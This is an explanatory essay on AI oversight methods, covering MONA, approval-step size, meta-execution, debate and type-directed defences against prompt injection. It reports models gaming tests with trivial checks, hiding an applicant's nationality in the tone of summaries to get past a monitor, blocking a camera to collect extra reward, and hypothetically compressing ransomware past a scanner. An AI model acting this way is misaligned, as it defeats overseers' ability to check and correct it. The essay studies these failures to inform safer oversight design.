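The experiment shows that an agent can use a small budget to push a model of human text into a simple pattern that few humans would follow. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because the conversation involved no unprecedented event, and the simplicity of silence doesn't come from maximising the reward.

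The paper's remedy is a more cautious imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda developed in 2022. It keeps every explanation that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action its lowest probability under any of them. Suppose Hugh's secretary will either accept or decline an invitation, and the chance of accepting is 0.6, 0.5 or 0.7 under three different explanations. The cautious imitator accepts with probability 0.5, declines with probability 0.3, and asks a human what to do with the remaining probability of 0.2.

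If the true explanation is among those it keeps, this imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the human would. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as one relative to the human, and an action that the human would never take stays impossible. The imitator also asks for help less and less often, since the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite. It stops and asks for help in unfamiliar situations, where an ordinary imitator would leave room for strange behaviour.

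Nobody yet knows how to build the imitator at a practical scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of plausible explanations, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. If every model in the group misses the same possibility, the imitator will be confident when it should ask for help.

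## Choosing how large a step to approve

After deciding which actions Arthur may take, designers still have to decide how much behaviour Hugh approves at a time. Christiano's example of a step that is too small is "write the current input to memory location 1724". Hugh knows exactly what this instruction does, but he can't say whether it is a good idea, because that depends on whether a later step reads location 1724 and how it uses the contents. A step can also be too large. If a plan has hundreds of parts, Hugh may approve it despite a harmful part because the rest looks good.

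Developers of current agents often choose a step of intermediate size, such as a single tool call, which is the unit of approval in UK AISI's Inspect software.

### One task at three sizes

Suppose Hugh wants Arthur to move five years of invoices to a new computer and delete the old copies. Arthur would carry out one plan by entering 20 commands, which take 1,000 keystrokes in total.

| Step | Approvals | What Hugh has to foresee | What one step can hide |
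|---|---|---|---|
| Keystroke | 1,000 | Which command Arthur is typing, and what the later commands will do | Almost nothing, though harmless keys can spell a harmful command |
| Command | 20 | How the later commands will use the result | A wrong folder name or a dangerous option |
| Plan | 1 | What happens after the whole job is done | One bad command among 20 |

Hugh has little basis for rating a single keystroke. If Arthur types "r", the command may turn out to be `rsync`, which copies files, or `rm`, which deletes them. Hugh could rate the "r" by the command he expects, but then he would be rating his own guess. The command doesn't run until Arthur presses Enter, so a sensible overseer would allow the other keys and judge the whole command at that point, in effect approving commands rather than keystrokes.

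Small steps also give Hugh more chances to make mistakes. If he reviews each command and wrongly refuses 2% of good ones, he will interrupt about a third of honest 20-command jobs. If he reviews each keystroke instead, he will interrupt more than 99% of honest jobs, even if he wrongly refuses only 0.5% of good keystrokes.

If Hugh approves a whole plan at once, he makes only one decision, but Arthur searches a much larger set of candidates. With 50 possible commands at each point, there are about $10^{34}$ plans of 20 commands, and Arthur looks for the one Hugh would rate highest. If Hugh approves one command at a time, Arthur only has to compare 50 commands at each of the 20 steps. This advantage disappears if Arthur picks each command partly for its effect on Hugh's later ratings, because Arthur is then searching whole plans again.

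### Rewarding one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages exactly this kind of search. It trains an agent to maximise the expected sum of its present and future rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\right]$$

Here $i$ is the current step, $T$ is the last one, and $\gamma$ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that counts only the current step. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the agent maximises

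$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

The first term is the immediate reward for taking action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. The second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to take actions that help only in the long run, but it learns them from the overseer's forecasts rather than from actual outcomes.

Suppose Arthur has reached the third of its 20 commands. It can check that the invoices copied correctly, which Hugh rates 0.8, or switch off the error log, which Hugh thinks is pointless but harmless and rates 0.5. If the log is off, Hugh will rate each of the remaining 17 commands 0.05 higher. With no discount, ordinary reinforcement learning credits switching off the log with 0.5 + 17 × 0.05 = 1.35, so Arthur learns to do it. Under MONA, Arthur compares 0.8 with 0.5 and checks the copies, even if Hugh doesn't realise that switching off the log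 would raise his later ratings.

This is close to Christiano's original decision rule, and the paper cites approval-directed agents as a similar idea. Developers can apply it with standard training algorithms. They let the agent complete some tasks, split the record of each task into single steps, add the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and train the agent on each step as if it were a separate task.

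Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Reinforcement learning doesn't keep an agent inside the spotlight. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, played moves that baffled top players. Researchers working on better oversight try to widen the spotlight. MONA leaves it as it is and removes the agent's incentive to go outside it, because the overseer gives no extra approval for a strategy that makes no sense to them. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe the aim as agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that humans can predict.

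Rating individual steps is an older practice. In 2022 and 2023, researchers gave language models feedback on each step of their solutions to mathematics problems, which they called process supervision. Process supervision doesn't prevent multi-step hacks if training still passes later rewards back to earlier steps. The agent then learns a process that looks good and also leads to a high final reward, whether or not the process deserves that reward.

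Designers can also choose something between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning by letting the agent look $M$ steps ahead. With the steps numbered so that $M = 1$ gives MONA, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I_j \;+\; r^A_{i+M-1}\right]$$

This rule counts nearby rewards almost fully and gives no direct weight to rewards past the horizon, whereas a discount makes distant rewards fade gradually. Later rewards can still have an indirect influence when $M$ is more than 1. If Arthur looks two steps ahead, its choice at step 3 depends on what it will do at step 4, which depends on the reward at step 5. The paper calls the effect of this dependence hard to predict but probably milder than the effect of optimising for the later rewards directly.

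### What the agent has a reason to control

The paper's main theorem uses a causal influence diagram, which has an arrow from each event to whatever it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through that thing, to a reward the agent is maximising. In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, there is such a path to every later reward:

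$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

The agent therefore has an incentive to control every state and reward from step $i$ to the end. A MONA agent's only rewards at step $i$ are $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, and the paths to them run only through $s_i$. By Theorem 3.1, the agent has an incentive to control $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, but no later state or reward. In the invoice job, Arthur has a reason to influence Hugh's rating of the third command, even by misleading him, but no reason to influence his rating of the fourth.

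The proof takes only a few lines because the result follows mostly from the diagram, which has no arrow from later events back to $r^A_i$. If Hugh waits to see how the job turns out before rating the third command, the diagram must include that arrow, and the incentive returns.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an agent that developers train to make money using a computer. It discovers that it can email ransomware to people, but a scanner on outgoing messages catches the malicious code. If the developers penalise the agent whenever the scanner finds something, ordinary reinforcement learning may teach it to compress the code first so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code gets no extra approval, even if the overseer has never thought about compression, because doing so looks no more useful to the overseer than sending it uncompressed.

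The theorem describes only what training rewards, and an agent may do other things. A language model that picked up some goal or "character" earlier in its training might pursue a multi-step hack even though MONA gave it no incentive to do so.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The paper tests MONA in three small environments, each of which allows a multi-step hack. Both methods receive the same rewards for each step and differ only in whether later rewards count towards earlier steps.

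In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness but ignored whether they covered the whole problem. The code earned a reward for the share of tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character, and this reward counted ten times as much as the reward for the tests. The team trained on 649 problems with ten random seeds for each method and kept 500 problems for evaluation. Gemini could already solve most such problems, so the team prompted it to act like a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

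After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was cheating heavily. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Returning `A` instead of `sorted(A)` also made the code eight characters shorter, which increased the reward by 0.016. The MONA model sorted the list. It earned less measured reward on average but did better on good tests that neither model had seen.

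Both models tried multi-step hacks during training. The hacks brought no benefit under MONA, because a trivial correct test scores the same as a thorough one when the reward for the code doesn't count.

In the second environment, the same kind of model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The team built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

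Over five seeds, MONA scored about 0.4 and ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above that. The monitor's average penalties were below 0.002 out of a possible 1 in both cases. To test whether the models were using nationality, the team changed only the nationality on each application. This greatly reduced the score of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning but made no difference to the MONA model's score.

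The cheating model had hidden each applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application listed her as Welsh, which meant the right answer was to accept, the summary made her finances sound healthy. When the application listed her as English, with the same figures, the summary stressed how little she had left over.

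The experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a model to pass itself coded messages from one step to the next, but not that the monitor taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. The team thinks the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

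The third environment is a 4 × 4 grid where an agent can push boxes into a hole. The designers want it to push in one box, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, so it earns the most by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. The team calculated the approval from a policy that always does the job properly and added random noise to imitate a less accurate overseer.

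In the experiment, the agent's planning horizon ranged from one move to the full 50. With perfect approval, the agent that looked one move ahead did the job properly, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. The noisier the approval, the further ahead the agent had to look to do the job at all. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the job but too short for it to block the camera.

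With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to do the job, but it cheated less than with very noisy approval. In another variation, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. It could safely look further ahead when it needed more boxes. Designers of real systems can't set the horizon this way, because they don't know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

The team also started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera. It unlearned the hack in about as many steps as a new agent took to learn the proper behaviour. MONA can therefore remove this hack after an agent has learned it, as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

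Another experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including hiding their spending limits in the size of their opening bids, but they always went back to competing, as they did under MONA. The team suspects problems with the training setup.

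### Approval that depends on outcomes

Hugh could make his ratings more accurate by seeing what an action leads to before he rates it. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan environment. After the agent wrote a summary, a frozen copy of the model used the summary to decide on the loan, and the result of that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent under training still made its own loan decisions, but they didn't affect the approval for its summaries, so it had no incentive to coordinate its summaries with those later decisions.

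The agent still returned to the hack. It learned that the frozen model was more likely to accept applicants with positive-sounding summaries, so it again used tone to convey nationality. When the team changed the nationality on the applications, the decisions changed too.

The paper lists six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of the approval | What can go wrong |
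|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself, and approves actions that would help her | The agent can't use any plan that she couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent may mislead her about the current action |
| A more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the forecast | The predictor may foresee a high reward from a hack without mentioning the hack |
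| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or the real world | The agent may nudge her into completing a hack without realising it |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can use any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | Everything that can go wrong in ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be right in many cases, because people can often judge a plan that they couldn't have come up with or carried out. Their main experiments used approvals of this kind. They also give an example of how the third could fail. Traders in a prediction market on the loan decisions might notice the coded nationality and correctly bet that the agent would score well. The overseer would see a confident forecast and approve the summary.

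None of the first three methods has to be quick. The overseer could commission a research project to rate one action, as long as the rating doesn't use the action's real consequences. The agent could explain its action before the overseer rates it, though according to the paper this makes single-step reward hacking more likely.

Even the first method can do better than copying the overseer. Suppose the approval for each action equals the reward the overseer would earn if she took over afterwards. Her own next action is among the agent's options, so the agent either takes it or finds a better one. The paper proves that an agent that does this at every step earns at least as much reward on average as she would have. However, if the reward is faulty, some of the extra reward may come from exploiting it.

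### The largest step an overseer can judge

MONA protects only against hacks that need more than one step. In the test-writing environment, for example, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. The model does this within the second step, so MONA does not discourage it. Similarly, if the agent with the ransomware could compress the code and send it in a single step, MONA would not discourage it from getting past the scanner that way.

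Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to use the largest unit they can evaluate accurately. Their argument, which they call pragmatic, is that single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones. In the invoice job, Hugh might find that he can judge a command together with the check that follows it, but starts to miss things when he reads five commands at once. He would then approve two commands at a time.

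The step must also be small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable damage in one go. Hugh may judge "delete the old invoices" correctly 99 times out of 100 and still want a smaller step, such as deleting one year's invoices at a time, because he couldn't undo a deletion he wrongly approved.

A safe step for a weak agent may be quite long. According to the paper, the limit on step size for a strongly superhuman agent may be severe, and nobody knows where it lies. Trial and error is a poor way to find it, because an overseer who misses a hack inside a large step will conclude that the step size is fine.

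Choosing how far ahead the agent looks raises the same problem. A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and gives it more scope for hacks, but the paper describes a three-step decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the better path and earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent can also stumble on a long hack if each stage happens to be rewarded within its horizon. The team considers this much less dangerous than an agent that searches for long hacks, but because it can happen, no simple theorem rules out long hacks by short-sighted agents.

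### Training a model to give the approval

The camera experiment used approval from a policy that could already do the job properly. A practical system would have to learn an approval model from data. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried learning one in the same environment.

Heath first checked the original result against data the MONA team had released. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time and did the job properly 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the job properly 99.9% of the time. These figures come from the original training runs, so they aren't an independent replication.

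Heath then trained two simple classifiers on examples of behaviour. One predicted how likely an action was to be part of proper behaviour, and the other how likely it was to be part of the hack. Heath subtracted the second prediction from the first to get the approval. With the best version, the agent never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time.

The lack of cheating is weak evidence here, because an agent that usually fails at everything has little chance to hack. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought back the hack. The second classifier also needed correctly labelled examples of the hack, whereas MONA is meant to work when the overseer can't recognise a hack.

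### The case against short-sighted training

Richard Ngo, another AI alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that rewarding only the current step makes training much harder without a clear gain in safety. Suppose Arthur sends a supplier an email. In ordinary reinforcement learning, Hugh can wait to reward Arthur until a useful reply arrives, and the algorithm credits the email with part of that reward. In short-sighted training, Hugh has to judge the email's value immediately. Ngo concluded that the overseer must understand in advance every method the agent is supposed to learn, and so must be more intelligent than the agent.

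Rohin Shah, later the senior author on the MONA paper, replied that somebody has to predict long-term effects in any case, because nobody can wait 100 years to give feedback on one action. He also expected amplification or debate to produce overseers more capable than the agents they train.

Ngo's second argument was mathematical. Any approval function $M$ is equivalent to a reward for a far-sighted agent:

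$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. Suppose Hugh rates an action 0.8, the best action after it would get 0.9, and there is no discount. The equivalent reward is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. A far-sighted agent adds the 0.9 it expects afterwards and gets 0.8, so it makes the same choices as the short-sighted one. Ngo inferred that the two kinds of training favour the same kinds of thinking, including long-term planning. He noted that the equivalence no longer holds if the agent can influence the training process, but he thought an agent was unlikely to tamper with its training code by accident.

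Shah accepted the mathematics and agreed that short-sighted training needn't produce short-sighted thinking. But he still saw a benefit in approval, because a small error in a reward can make a catastrophe the best option, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. He mentioned an agent that learned to drive a racing boat in circles to collect points. A person who had to approve each steering move would not have approved of that. Ngo answered that a person watching closely enough to approve each action could also have corrected the reward.

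They disagreed most about manipulation. Ngo imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict how the book will continue. If she can predict it well enough, she in effect reads the propaganda, it persuades her, and she approves the paragraph. If she can't, she also can't judge other detailed plans, such as a plan for which bolts a rocket will need months later.

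Ngo also expected short-sighted training to produce agents that seek power, since power helps with most goals an overseer might have. One commenter doubted this, because many largely separate approvals would have to add up to a dangerous policy. Ngo replied that the approvals aren't separate if the overseer judges every action by whether it will lead to the same result.

In 2020 Shah suggested that an overseer could watch everything an agent did and then rate each action. Ngo objected that if the agent's actions had fooled the overseer by the end, she would approve of all of them. The later loan experiment with the frozen model supports this objection, and MONA forbids such after-the-fact approval.

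The experiments also show that the same step-by-step rewards can produce an agent that cheats or an honest one, depending on whether later rewards count. This is consistent with Ngo's equivalence, which compares a short-sighted agent with a far-sighted one that receives a specially converted reward. The experiments don't test his novel-writing case, since none of their overseers had to forecast a long and difficult project.

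*Open Problems with Myopia* raises a different problem, which applies even to an agent that cares only about its current step. If the agent is unsure which situation it is in, it may do better to avoid an action that would hurt it in another situation it could be in. An agent that can't tell whether it is in training or in use might therefore deceive its overseers if it expects to gain more than it would lose.

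Developers would also have to decide whether MONA is worth using. Farquhar and colleagues recommend it for current systems only where developers can't tolerate even a low rate of hidden failures. Otherwise, they prefer better monitoring. Many chatbots already get some of the benefit, because people rate their responses one at a time. One critic doubted that the AI systems that will soon speed up safety research will have long-term hacks that nobody can see, and would rather put the effort into other precautions. A defender replied that developers may see the individual failures and patch each one without realising that long-term optimisation is causing them all.

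## Free-form text and code as actions

Suppose one of Arthur's 50 permitted actions is to send Hugh any two-word message. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, Arthur can write 10,000 × 10,000 = $10^8$ such messages. That is about two million times as many actions as the other 49 combined, so shortening the rest of the list would barely reduce the total. Seven words give $10^{28}$ messages, and a 100-word letter gives $10^{400}$. Most of these are gibberish, but even at a realistic 5.5 bits of choice per word, there are more than $10^{165}$ sensible letters of 100 words.

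If a letter has 20 places where Arthur can choose between two equally good wordings, Hugh would rate about a million versions of it alike. Arthur's choice among them could convey information to another reader without Hugh noticing, as the tone of the loan summaries did in the MONA experiments.

Code is text that a computer carries out. If the list includes "run a script", Arthur can do anything the computer's permissions allow, including actions the designers deliberately left off the list. A single line can download a file and run whatever it contains, so the list effectively includes every program anyone might put in that file. Hugh can read the script first, but no general method can work out everything a program will do from its text. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) replaces free-form commands with structured requests, which helped cut successful attacks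 from 98.3% to 7.7%, though the system also refused 11.1% of legitimate requests.

### Text that affects its reader

Hugh can safely rate "archive this message", but to rate a letter he has to read it, and reading it may change how he judges. Christiano uses "attack" for any sequence of messages that makes someone stop behaving cooperatively. An attack might be a threat, a trick, or a clever argument for sabotaging the project.

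Adding reviewers protects against random lapses, but not against flaws that everyone overlooks or an argument in the letter that would convince all of them.

Amplification can make this worse, because consulting more copies of the overseer raises the chance that one of them encounters an attack. That copy can then pass the argument on to the others.

### How much text people can check

Designers could try to find the attacks in advance. Christiano estimates that one person producing a test question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 in a year. At that rate, ten people would need 50 years to reach 100 million. He expects the work to take much less time, because people who look for attacks should find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. Ten people would then need between three weeks and five years.

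Christiano would feel "pretty safe" assuming that $10^8$ random questions contain no attack on a careful overseer, by which he means a thoughtful researcher who knows about the likely dangers. He would feel "pretty unsafe" with $10^{30}$, and he doesn't know where in between attacks would start to appear. These are untested intuitions. Testing $10^{30}$ questions directly is hopeless, since even with the thousandfold speed-up it would take one person about $5 \times 10^{21}$ years.

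Random testing can also miss attacks. If testers try $10^8$ random questions and find no attack, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in $10^8$ are attacks. An agent that searches for these rare exceptions may still find one. To rule out attacks completely, people would have to check every input the overseer could ever see.

William Saunders therefore treats Christiano's two numbers as the sizes of two complete sets of inputs and converts them into amounts of text and pictures. The smaller set corresponds to 26.6 bits and the larger to 99.7 bits.

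| Kind of input | Saunders's range | Recalculated range |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale pixels with 16 shades | 6 to 24 | 6 to 24 |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 to 20 | 5 to 21 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 to 7 | 2 to 7 |
| Words of typical English | 10 to 38 | About 5 to 18 |

Only the last row changes much. Saunders's range implies about 2.6 bits per word, which is too low. In 1951 Claude Shannon calculated 2.62 bits per *letter* of English from word frequencies, so Saunders may have applied a figure for letters to words. Shannon's calculation gives 11.8 bits per word, or a range of 2 to 8 words. Readers predict text better when they also use context, and a common estimate is then about one bit per character. That is about 5.5 bits for a word and the space after it, which gives the range in the table.

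The length limit therefore ranges from about an email subject line, which is safe, to one ordinary sentence, which is unsafe. Hugh can't judge Arthur's letters under either limit if he has to read each one whole.

### Showing each evaluator a small piece

Christiano's remedy lets Arthur write long letters but limits what any one evaluator sees. Saunders calls an evaluator under this limit a low-bandwidth overseer. It only looks at inputs from a small finite set, and it passes anything larger to other copies of itself without reading it. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the input as possible. Saunders thinks Christiano believes that after enough rounds of amplification, a high-bandwidth overseer would probably encounter a successful attack.

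In this method, called meta-execution, copies of the overseer exchange short messages that contain text and pointers (written here in square brackets) to other messages. A copy can open a pointer, create another copy, ask a copy a question, or finish by giving an answer. Opening a pointer or asking a question uses part of a fixed budget.

Suppose Arthur wants to write to a supplier, "We accept your price for the whole year", but Hugh has allowed it to make commitments only for a month at a time. The check might go like this:

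1. The first copy sees "Should Arthur send [letter], given [instructions]?" Without opening either pointer, it asks a second copy, "How long does [letter] commit us for?"
2. The second copy has another copy split the letter into [phrase 1] and [phrase 2]. It then asks a third copy, "What length of time does [phrase 2] describe?"
3. The third copy opens the pointer, sees "for the whole year", and answers "twelve months".
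4. Other copies go through the instructions in the same way and report that the limit is one month.
5. The first copy compares the two answers and rejects the letter.

No copy reads the whole letter. The group can also write long texts this way, by asking for the first character of a reply, then for the rest, and determining each character with yes-or-no questions about its numerical code.

The aim is security amplification, which means combining overseers into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. Developers would train a new overseer to behave like the group, build a new group from copies of that overseer, and repeat. Each round should multiply the difficulty of finding an attack.

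Christiano gives the example of an overseer who fails on seeing the words "not playing solitaire". If a group of copies of this overseer reads a letter in pieces, an attacker can't simply put the phrase in the letter. The attacker has to get the copies to write the phrase to one another, and the copies can make that harder by varying their wording at random. Varying the wording doesn't help if the dangerous phrase is as common as "one more".

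A misleading argument is harder to deal with. The copies can check each step by asking whether [conclusion] follows from [first premise] and [second premise], and then check how they answered that question. But some bad arguments might stay convincing at every level of inspection, and no number of rounds would remove them. Christiano finds it hard to think of an example, and he isn't sure such an argument should count as an attack.

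He later added that meta-execution can't work on its own, although he still considered the general approach plausible.

### An overseer as a lookup table

If an overseer has only $10^8$ possible inputs, people can record its response to each one and use the record in place of the overseer. At 200,000 responses per person per year, this would take 500 people one year. A group of these overseers is then a program that looks up entries in a table and combines them. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that enough copies of such a table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

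As with Hugh's table of ratings for 50 actions, people can check every entry in advance but not every way of combining the entries.

It is also unclear whether any table of this size is enough. Christiano asks whether groups of such limited overseers would still be "universal", meaning that they could become arbitrarily capable as they grow, or would get stuck at some level. He thinks that if amplification works at all, there is about a 50% chance that it will rest on a small core of reasoning that people understand, rather than a messy one learned from humans.

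People may not be clever enough to write such a table. One participant in the discussion suggested that a high-bandwidth group could write it, since a group that is likely to encounter an attack in $10^{20}$ steps might finish the table safely in $10^{15}$. Another pointed out that if the group went wrong, it could hide an attack in the table that would work on the people checking it.

### When a subquestion is simpler than its question

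Splitting a question up improves security only if the parts are simpler in the right sense. Christiano imagines a well-meaning person who picks questions at random by many different methods. If $\mu(Q)$ is the probability of picking question $Q$, its complexity is

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$$

A question that comes up once in $10^8$ picks has a complexity of 26.6 bits, and one that comes up once in $10^{30}$ picks has a complexity of 99.7 bits.

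Half the time, the person picks a random question and then picks one of the $N$ subquestions that arise in answering it. If questions $Q_1, Q_2, \dots$ all lead to the subquestion $Q'$, then

$$\mu(Q') \ge \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i)$$

The subquestion is therefore simpler than $Q$ if $Q$ accounts for less than $1/(2N)$ of that sum. With 16 subquestions, the limit is 1/32. Someone who sees only the subquestion must have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing $Q$, so the subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information about $Q$.

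"What length of time does [phrase] describe?" easily meets this condition, because it could come up when checking almost any letter, contract or timetable. If 320 equally likely questions lead to it, it is at least ten times as likely as any one of them, and so at least 3.3 bits simpler. But "How long does Hugh's letter to his steel supplier commit him for?" reveals nearly everything about the question it came from, so splitting it off gains little.

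The plan depends on whether the group can split every question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack on a single overseer. If the simplest attack is 60 bits long and the group can split everything into 30-bit pieces, no copy ever faces an attack. If the group can't split some questions into pieces shorter than 70 bits, some copies have to answer questions that might be attacks.

The same scale measures how strongly someone has selected the inputs. With $k$ bits of selection, each question is at most $2^k$ times as likely to reach a copy as it would be under $\mu$, so the probability of an attack is also at most $2^k$ times as high. If one in a billion questions drawn from $\mu$ is an attack, 10 bits of selection raise the probability to at most about one in a million. This is the quantilizer's bound with $2^k$ in place of $1/q$.

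Christiano says this can't be the right definition of complexity and that he expects somebody to find a better one. The argument shows what a security proof would need, but not that real tasks meet the condition.

### What the pieces leave out

Wei Dai's standard example in objecting is translation. A fluent speaker who sees a whole French sentence can often translate it without being able to explain how. Low-bandwidth overseers can't use this knowledge, because none of them sees the whole sentence. Christiano accepts that their translations would be worse. After enough rounds, the group might know no French at all and only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary.

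Christiano's alternative is to work out the meaning explicitly. The copies try every way of cutting a sentence in two, list the plausible meanings of both parts, and judge which combinations make sense. Dai asked how this would work for a 20-word sentence about undisciplined schoolchildren who "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". The sentence can be cut in 19 places, and repeated cutting gives about 1.8 billion ways to divide it. The copies could avoid most of that work by reusing answers, since the sentence contains only 210 different unbroken phrases. But Christiano wasn't sure that they could find a second meaning Dai had in mind without searching a very large database of English usage.

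Dai also worried that the intermediate skills might be harder to learn than the task. Neural networks can learn translation from pairs of sentences, but meta-execution would need overseers that can do linguistics. If linguists have missed some important concept, every copy will miss it too, and running the process again with different random choices won't help.

Mistakes are also hard to trace. A programmer debugging translation software can check whether an intermediate result sounds right, but a low-bandwidth overseer can't. Saunders suggested starting from a corrected translation and asking, at each step, which answers should have been different. Dai replied that several answers might be equally to blame. Christiano would add each failure to a store of experience that the group could consult in later decisions, as he didn't expect to repair the steps in the way Saunders suggested. How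 the group would use that store efficiently remains an open question.

A decomposition can also introduce a danger that none of its parts contains. To decide what to do, a copy might ask, "What does the user want?" and then, "Which action is best according to [those wants]?" Each question is harmless alone, but together they create an agent that searches for the action that scores highest on an imperfect model of the user's values, which is the kind of search the overseers were supposed to make safe. The people who design the decomposition have to understand this problem, because checking the entries one by one won't reveal it.

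### Recognising a picture from a few pixels

In reply to such doubts, Christiano described a game he had played three times. Two debaters try to convince a judge about the contents of an image the judge can't see. One says it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, and supports this by saying two lines meet at about 60 degrees along the edge of the left ear. If they still disagree when they get down to a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. Christiano thought an honest debater could win quite easily. A low-bandwidth group could then classify the image by following the same claims in reverse, from pixels to lines to ears to cats.

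This works when people can say what distinguishes the categories. The reply to Christiano was that people can also tell apart photographs of two similar faces without knowing how they differ. In such cases, an honest debater might have no simpler claim to offer.

OpenAI built a small version of the game with handwritten digits, in which debaters who see the whole image take turns revealing single pixels to a judge. A more recent experiment, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge 4 of them. On the digits, a judge trained on random cells was right 60.6% of the time. With the most helpful cells, the same judge could have reached 99.2%.

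The experiment then let an agent choose both an answer and the cells that would best persuade the judge. As the agent optimised harder, its answers were correct less often, and accuracy fell by 3.1% to 22.8% across six sets of images. Adding an opponent who chose half the cells kept accuracy roughly level, but never more than 2.9% above the accuracy with an agent that chose cells at random. A judge trained on cells chosen by a persuasive agent reached 95.8% accuracy on the digits without an opponent.

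Showing an overseer very little therefore offers no protection if the agent chooses what the overseer sees. In meta-execution the copies choose which pointers to open, so Arthur has less control over what they see than the agent in this experiment. But Arthur still writes the letter and can try to predict which parts the copies will open.

### Templates, typed fields and short hints

Designers can also restrict the text itself. Suppose Arthur may confirm or cancel a delivery by sending a standard letter that names one of 20 suppliers and one of the next 365 dates. There are 2 × 20 × 365 = 14,600 possible letters. At a minute each, Hugh could read them all in about six weeks. If the designers add a space for a two-word reason, the number of possible letters rises to about $1.5 \times 10^{12}$.

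Security researchers use similar limits to protect agents from instructions hidden in documents. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) split an agent into two parts. One part reads untrusted text but can't act. The other can act, but it receives only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list from the first part. For example, the acting part of a shopping agent doesn't see customer reviews, only a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly each one supports the product and a number for how relevant it is. In an agent that fixes bugs, the acting part can receive a file name, a line number and the type of bug.

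In tests on shopping, scheduling and bug fixing, no injected instruction succeeded. The method doesn't deal with false information, so a fake review can still get a product a score of 9 out of 10. The range of a field matters as much as its type. A score from 0 to 10 has 11 possible values, while a 30-digit number has about as many as the set Christiano considers unsafe. Such a number is much less likely than a sentence to persuade anyone, but two cooperating programs could use it to pass a message. For this reason, Jacob and colleagues limit how many values the agent can receive at once.

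Another design resembles Christiano's pointers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an acting model that refers to untrusted text only by variable name. It can use a second model to find an email address in a document, store the result as a variable, and send a message to that address without reading it. This protects the acting model but not whoever opens the text. It also rules out any decision that depends on the text's contents.

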